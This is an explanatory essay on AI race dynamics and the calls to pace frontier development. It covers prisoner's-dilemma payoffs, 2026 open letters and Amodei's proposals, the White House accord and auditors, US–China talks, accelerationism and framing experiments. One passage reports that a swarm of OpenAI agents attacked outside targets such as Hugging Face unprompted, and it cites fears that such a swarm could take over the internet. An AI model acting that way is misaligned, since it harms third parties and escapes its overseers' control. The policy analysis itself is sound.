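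A country can keep a constraint that its rival breaks, as long as the rival's advantage is small. The United States kept its promise to give up germ weapons while the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous arsenal, but the Soviet Union gained very little from it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germ weapons are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that uses them. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that competition rewards the less constrained. The Soviet Union collapsed with its arsenal unused, and the United States has not restarted its own programme, although it still accuses Russia and North Korea of having one.

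### What made restraint hold

Whether restraint lasts depends partly on the number of parties, the chance of detecting cheating, the gain from cheating and the penalty for it. The table compares the three cases with limiting how fast developers improve advanced AI.

| | Törbel's pasture | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | Limits on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties that matter | One village | A few large producers at first, later every country | Any state with modern laboratories | A small number of leading developers, mostly in two countries |
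| Detection | Neighbours count the cows | Instruments abroad detect the gas | Weak, and no inspections | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Gain from cheating | A little more cheese | Small once substitutes exist | Small for a nuclear power | Possibly decisive |
| Penalty | Fines | Loss of trade and funding | A complaint that a great power can veto | None agreed |

These conditions interact, as detection and the gain from cheating do in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Each player earns 3 a round while both cooperate, and a lone cheater earns 5. Suppose that once the cheating is discovered, both players defect from then on and earn 1 a round, and that each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn 30 in total. A cheater can expect 14 if discovered after one round, 28.7 after six and 30.9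 after seven, so cheating earns more than cooperating only if it goes unnoticed for at least seven rounds.

Cheating is therefore worthwhile if it takes seven or more rounds to discover. A six-year delay did little harm to the Montreal Protocol, because the ozone layer changes slowly and the cheats were making foam more cheaply. The same delay would make an agreement on AI nearly useless, because a developer that secretly continued its work for even one year might gain a lead its rivals could never make up.

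### The calls to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position in terms of game theory.

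The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a pause.

By September some of them were asking for more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face,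 without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in this way.
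- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting progress, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

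Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. The White House pushed back, and critics in Beijing called the essay fearmongering.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to put the idea into practice. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over their own development completely. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use regulation to hold back its competitors.

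Amodei also claims that competition can spread constraints, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, companies copy constraints from each other to compete for staff, which is plausible where skilled staff are scarce and care about safety. But the evidence is the company's own account, and Amodei himself thinks a slowdown is still necessary despite this effect.

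### What has been agreed

On 29 September, Trump, Musk and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding. It created no new legal requirements, though its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, *Trump's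 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House said they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

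The United States and China have agreed on less. When President Xi visited Trump in September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was resisting broader cooperation. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

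The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
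|---|---|
| Safety teams and external auditors at six American companies | Agreed, voluntary, due by 31 December |
| Minimum internal standards at the same companies | Agreed, voluntary, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Resident evaluators with employee-like access | In progress at Anthropic, proposed for other developers |
| A US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Agreed according to Bessent, with no explanation of how it would work |
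| A law setting speed limits on AI development | Proposed by Amodei |
| An international limit on the pace of AI development | Proposed, with no terms agreed |

No company or government has agreed to a shared limit on how fast it develops AI. The White House accord provides monitors but sets no limit for them to enforce, unlike the villagers of Törbel, who restricted their cows as well as counting them. The monitoring may still be useful, since the companies promise to fix the problems that auditors find and a later law could build on it.

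Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and under the accord each AI company hires its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how this arrangement affects audits in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported illegal emissions as legal. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less.

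### Could an agreement on AI last?

The small number of parties is the condition that most favours an agreement. A few companies build the most advanced models, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips. But others can catch up, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot let anyone download their strongest models. If only the leading developers slowed down, their lead would therefore shrink.

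Detection is harder, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. A laboratory could also make progress through better algorithms without building anything. Amodei's resident evaluators address this problem at companies that admit them. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies would not be enough, and proposes a United Nations process to design verification that can work between rivals, based on experience with arms control.

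If Amodei is right that AI now accelerates its own development, the gain from cheating is the condition least favourable to an agreement, because a small lead could grow quickly. If he is wrong, cheating would bring an ordinary commercial advantage and be easier to deter, but the slowdown would also be less urgent.

Governments have penalties they could use. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer to comply with American export controls, so Washington can already stop an American company from offering a model. Its main economic weapon against China is control over access to advanced chips. The members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade, but any country could escape their restrictions by joining. China cannot end the chip controls by agreeing to develop AI more slowly, so the controls give it no reason to agree. CNA's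 *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the United States imposed new curbs around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei wants to keep the controls because they preserve the lead that he thinks makes a slowdown safe. That is a serious argument, but it relies on holding China back with the same controls that others might offer to relax in exchange for its cooperation.

### Do the calls refute themselves?

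If competition compels companies to race, a sceptic may see little reason to take their calls for a slowdown seriously. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, agrees that the risks are real and that developers are not being careful enough. But in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) thinks the case for slowing down "doesn't hang together" because it mixes sincere worry with self-interest.

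Goertzel starts from the biologist E. O. Wilson's account of human evolution. Selection among individuals favours people who look after themselves and their own, while selection among groups favours people who make sacrifices for their tribe. Individual selection alone would have made us like tigers, and group selection alone would have made us like ants, but we inherited both kinds of motive. In a small band, what was good for one person was usually good for everyone. In a society of millions the two often conflict, and people hide the conflict from themselves with flattering stories about their behaviour. Goertzel sees the same pattern in Amodei and in the rivalry between the United States and China.

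On this view, competition would shape the calls for restraint as well as the race, because each company would favour the limits that hurt its rivals most. Amodei gives the sceptic some support in his first essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". American companies may well cooperate on those terms, but another group has little reason to join them if they are cooperating to stay ahead of it.

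Agreements hold competitors back mainly by changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. If defecting also carries an expected penalty of more than 2, each player does better to cooperate whatever the other does. A company can therefore race today and sincerely ask for a rule against racing, just as the Staffordshire potters employed children while petitioning Parliament to stop them from doing so. Hardin's "mutual coercion" rests on the same reasoning.

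An agreement to hold back can work even when its supporters have mixed motives. DuPont expected to profit from the end of CFCs, and its support still helped to protect the ozone layer. A proposer's self-interest is a reason to examine the terms closely, especially whether the same limits bind the proposer.

Developers could also make their restraint conditional. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop the relevant work and notify the others, who would stop similar work until adequate safeguards were in place. The developer that reports a danger would then fall less far behind its rivals. But a developer that expected the report to halt its own work might avoid running the test or hide the result, so the scheme would need outside evaluators at every participating company. The United States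 and China have so far announced a channel for reporting incidents, but no inspections.

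## What follows from believing that the race cannot be stopped?

The AI developers who called for a slowdown in 2026 said none of them could slow down alone. Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, start from nearly the same premise. They conclude that people should welcome the race, while some developers conclude that careful people should lead it, and campaigners conclude that the competitors must agree to slow it down.

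None of these conclusions follows from the premise alone. If competition had already settled everything, advice would be pointless, so each group must think that people can still change something. Each must also assume something about what is good or how others will behave.

| Conclusion | What people can still change | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome the race | How soon the result arrives | The result is good, and sooner is better |
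| Lead the race | Who builds the most powerful systems | The leader will stay careful, and joining will not make the race much more dangerous |
| Coordinate | Whether the competitors keep racing | Enough of them would accept limits that others can check |

### Welcoming the process

Since the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land has described capitalism as a runaway process that ends in machine intelligence. He wrote in *Meltdown* (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In *Against Orthogonality*, a 2013 blog post, he argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one with any other goal, and then asked, "Do you really want to fight this?"

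Predicting that the race cannot be stopped does not settle whether people should resist it. People often have good reason to resist something they expect to lose to, because resistance can delay the loss or limit the damage. To reach his conclusion, Land also has to value intelligence for its own sake, whatever happens to people. He does, and Alexander disagrees with him on this point.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a more cheerful version of the idea. One of its founding posts reads, "You cannot stop the acceleration. You might as well embrace it." The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author called bayeslord explained the thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They wanted to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more energy. They also wrote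 that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future of machines without people could satisfy them.

Verdon has cited the physicist Jeremy England, who in 2013 derived a limit on anything that copies itself:

q / T + Δs ≥ ln(g / δ).

Here g is the rate at which the thing makes copies and δ is the rate at which copies fall apart. The heat released in making one copy is q, T is the temperature, and Δs is the change in the internal entropy, or disorder, of the materials (in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1). If copies appear 1,000 times as fast as they decay, the left-hand side must be at least 6.9. England's formula therefore sets a lower limit on the heat and disorder that copying must together produce. It does not predict which copiers will appear, and both mould on bread and a civilisation satisfy it. England has also suggested that matter driven by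 an energy source may, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate energy well, but something can dissipate energy very well without being intelligent, as a forest fire does.

Even a proven tendency towards machine civilisation would not make one desirable. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. The sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable, but nobody thinks we should therefore make it uninhabitable sooner. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page saw digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Even if that step is natural, whether it is desirable is a separate question.

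Hendrycks accepts much of the accelerationists' prediction but rejects their conclusion, and he wants governments and developers to counteract selection for less constrained systems. He gives the example of a lion that kills a rival's cubs, where natural selection explains the behaviour but does not justify it.

Some accelerationists do argue that the result would be good. The investor Marc Andreessen claimed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. This is a serious argument, and critics have to answer it by comparing the lives AI might save with the lives it might endanger. But it doesn't depend on the race being unstoppable, since a warning against slowing AI down assumes that people can slow it down.

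### Leading the race

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email later came out in a lawsuit. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its existence in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company writes, it is better to have "safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave that position to others.

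Whether a careful developer reduces the risk by joining the race depends on how its arrival affects the other developers. In a hypothetical example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer wins and 30% if a reckless one does. If the careful developer stays out, a reckless one wins and the risk is 30%. If it joins and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 20%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by half, to 15% and 45%, the average is again 30%, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out.

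The history of AI companies gives some reason to worry about this. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each time, the founders could argue that the existing leaders were not careful enough, and each new company added a competitor.

Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google and Microsoft rushed out rivals. Anthropic's restraint did not stop chatbots from arriving, which supports the premise that AI was coming regardless. But OpenAI, which set off the rush, was founded to make AI development safer, so the episode can also be used to argue that developers who join the race for safety's sake may speed it up.

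In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered a partial remedy, promising to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter let OpenAI decide which projects qualified, and the company still competes with Anthropic.

The argument also relies on a judgement about who "we" are. In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Kampmark (2026) rejects Amodei's proposal that democracies should first agree on limits among themselves, arguing that a small elite has controlled AI development under every political system. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after more than three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A person can therefore accept that the race is dangerous, work for a company that promises to run it carefully, and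 come to think the promise is not enough.

### Agreeing to slow down

The premise that no competitor can stop the race may mean that none can stop it alone, or that they could not stop it even together. Campaigners read it in the first, narrower sense. A multipolar trap supports only that reading, because a binding agreement could still get everyone out of the trap.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter describing AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said that otherwise "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. This is evidence that appeals to individual companies fail, as we would expect if the companies are in the race the letter described. It is weaker evidence that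 a binding agreement would fail, because nobody had offered the companies one.

In The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), the commentator Geoffrey Douglas argues that Amodei's own reasoning makes a slowdown almost impossible. China could smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or steal American models, and the same AI system can serve civilian and military purposes. The United States would have to hold back before knowing whether China would do the same. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could verify an agreement, and campaigners have to answer them. But competition alone does not make the problem impossible to solve, and better verification would weaken most of Douglas's objections.

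### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts the premise that the race cannot be stopped. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an arms race between two players. Building weapons uses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Grace then adds a chance that, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose 10 units. The table shows one player's average result.

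| Chance that building ends in catastrophe | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice if there is no risk of catastrophe and the worse choice if catastrophe is certain. At a 50% risk, each player does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable if both race or both hold back.

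Let p be the chance of catastrophe. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p and holding back is worth 0, so building is better when p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better when p is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, building is better only if the rival also builds.

Grace's figures make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If a player counts extinction as ten times worse, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, and the upper one stays at 90%. Over most of the range, each player then wants to match the other.

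In such a game, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, a player with Grace's original payoffs should build if the rival is more than 20% likely to build. A player who considers extinction ten times worse than defeat should build only if that likelihood exceeds 92%. Persuading this second player that the rival will certainly race therefore gives it a reason to race.

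The players may also disagree about the danger. A player who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% will build in either version of the game, and a more worried rival is then better off building too. Influential people do disagree in this way. Douglas quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" and that those raising fears talk of "things that won't happen". A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Sharing evidence about the risks could therefore slow a race as much as a treaty would, but only if it convinces the optimists.

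Grace's more detailed model lets each player divide its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work. A player who also ignores safety wins half the time, while one who works only on safety never wins. But half of that player's safety work also benefits the rival, so if the risk falls in proportion, it drops from 7% to 3.5%. In Grace's model, this reduction is worth more than a chance of winning an unsafe race. The result depends on rivals using the research, and Grace says the models are flawed and their results are sensitive to the numbers.

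Grace lists valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics has slowed, as evidence that people can hold back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have avoided cloning people or genetically modifying babies without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Technologies have also been delayed without anyone objecting to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

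These cases refute the claim that someone always develops a valuable technology as fast as possible. They are weaker evidence about AI in 2026, because a country that delayed a vaccine did not expect a rival to use it for conquest. Genetic modification is the closest comparison, since it might make a country more competitive, but only after a generation. Grace's broader criticism, that people who worry about AI tend to treat even slight pressure as unlimited, is still useful.

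Companies now say openly that they are racing. Grace accepts this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), but says the prizes may not be what the companies think. She compares her position to telling chess champions, who are certainly playing chess, that they are not at a chess tournament. In a 2023 essay for Time, she compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice for everybody, so a careful sprinter gains little by getting ahead of a careless one.

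### Does talk of a race help to cause it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race can be stopped. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that American companies and officials justified going faster by citing a race with China to superintelligence, even though there was little evidence that China's government was in such a race. In 2018, he and Stephen Cave had warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, by making rivals suspicious and discouraging discussion of safety.

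The public record partly supports him. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. China's 2017 strategy aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. AGI was not the focus of either plan, but Chinese companies were more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke of building superintelligence. A government may also hide a programme or change its mind, so the absence of a public plan for AGI is only limited reassurance.

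The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent for a mistaken belief helping to start a real race. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The United States still deployed more than 1,000 such missiles on land, and the Soviet Union then built even more. Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistaken belief by boasting, and it was only one cause of the race.

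Fiction can also make a race seem inevitable. In *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, developers believe that they must continue or "catastrophically lose to China". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes this passage and dismisses the scenario as "speculative science fiction". That is slightly unfair, because the scenario has a second ending in which developers slow down. Nobody has measured whether the scenario left readers more inclined to race or to stop.

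### The Wall Street Game

An experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) is the best-known evidence that a name can change how people compete. Forty-eight American students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The experimenters called it the "Community Game" for some pairs and the "Wall Street Game" for others, and changed nothing else. Players cooperated roughly two-thirds of the time in the Community Game and one-third in the Wall Street Game. Dormitory advisers had chosen students they thought especially likely to cooperate or defect, but their predictions did not predict how the students played.

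Later results are less consistent. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) compares eleven experiments, including small ones by Brandts and Schwieren and by De Haan and Van Veldhuizen. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the largest, with 448 participants. *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, 2020) found the effect when players could only cooperate or defect, but not when they could choose how much to cooperate.

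| Experiment | Names compared | Extra cooperation under "Community" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues, 2004 | Community and Wall Street | 34.6 |
| Brandts and Schwieren, 2009 | Community and Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012 | Community and Stock Market | 18.5 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, 2015 | Community and Banker | −8.9 |
| Columbus and colleagues, 2020 | Community and Stock Exchange | 10.7 |

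The 2023 paper adds an experiment in Zurich in which 188 people, in groups of four, decided how much of their money to put into a shared fund. The game was called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. The name made no difference when people decided only once, but over ten rounds they gave more in the Community Game. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) instead reports higher contributions under the Wall Street name, in a game where some players moved first.

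A game's name may work by changing what players expect of each other. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the difference vanished when the players moved in turn or when only one of them controlled her own choice. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, illustrate this with an invented game. Two players earn 9 each if both choose A and 7 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets nothing and the other gets 8. A is the better choice only if a player is more than 87.5% sure that the other will choose it too. Calling this the "let's get 9 game" might give players that confidence, while "let's get 7" might destroy it. Columbus and colleagues instead found that the name changed how far players thought their interests conflicted.

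This is weak evidence about how states behave. The students played for small sums and knew almost nothing about each other, so the game's name was one of their few clues. Governments have intelligence services, long histories with their rivals and voters to answer to. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when the game represented "international negotiations" than when it represented "economic bargaining", but they were not diplomats. People may also call AI development a race because the companies are already racing. The experiments show that a label can affect cooperation in some settings, which makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim plausible but does not establish it for the US or Chinese government.

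### Naming the trap

Those who warn about multipolar traps can reply that people have to recognise a trap before they can leave it. The Staffordshire potters described theirs to Parliament to get a law. Laboratory evidence supports a version of this reply. Moskowitz and Piff, in *Cooperation*, describe experiments in which groups talked for five minutes before playing. Members who explicitly promised to cooperate mostly kept their word, even when their choices were anonymous. Other groups used the time to agree on "every person for themselves". Talking helped when it ended in a promise, but describing the trap might make cooperation less likely if it leaves people resigned to it.

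Enforcement may matter as well. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports two experiments in which the players' choices had moral labels. The labels increased cooperation only in the experiment where partners punished those who defected.

Campaigners have made Moloch the best-known image of the AI trap. Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, explained the idea in a 2023 TED talk on competition in AI. A podcast episode about *Visualizing Moloch*, the Future of Life Institute's short film on the AI race, came out on 29 September 2026, the day Trump and the AI companies signed their accord. Douglas, a critic of a slowdown, compares the choice between going too fast and falling behind to Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters on either side of a strait in Greek myth.

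The image of a demon is easy to remember and lets people criticise a system without accusing each other, which may help rivals negotiate. But it can also hide who is making the decisions, which was Carrigan's complaint about Tegmark. Campaigners can avoid this by naming the decision they want changed, such as a release date or an export rule, and the person who can change it.

Denying a real race is also dangerous. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of catastrophe, a player who wrongly assumes that the rival will hold back ends up with −10 instead of −6. Wrongly assuming that the rival will build lowers the player's payoff by only 1 at first, but if the rival responds by building, both players get −6 when they could have had 0. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme shows that a rival may be racing while its officials deny it. The missile gap was an example of the opposite error,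 which satellite photographs, rather than arguments about human nature, finally corrected.
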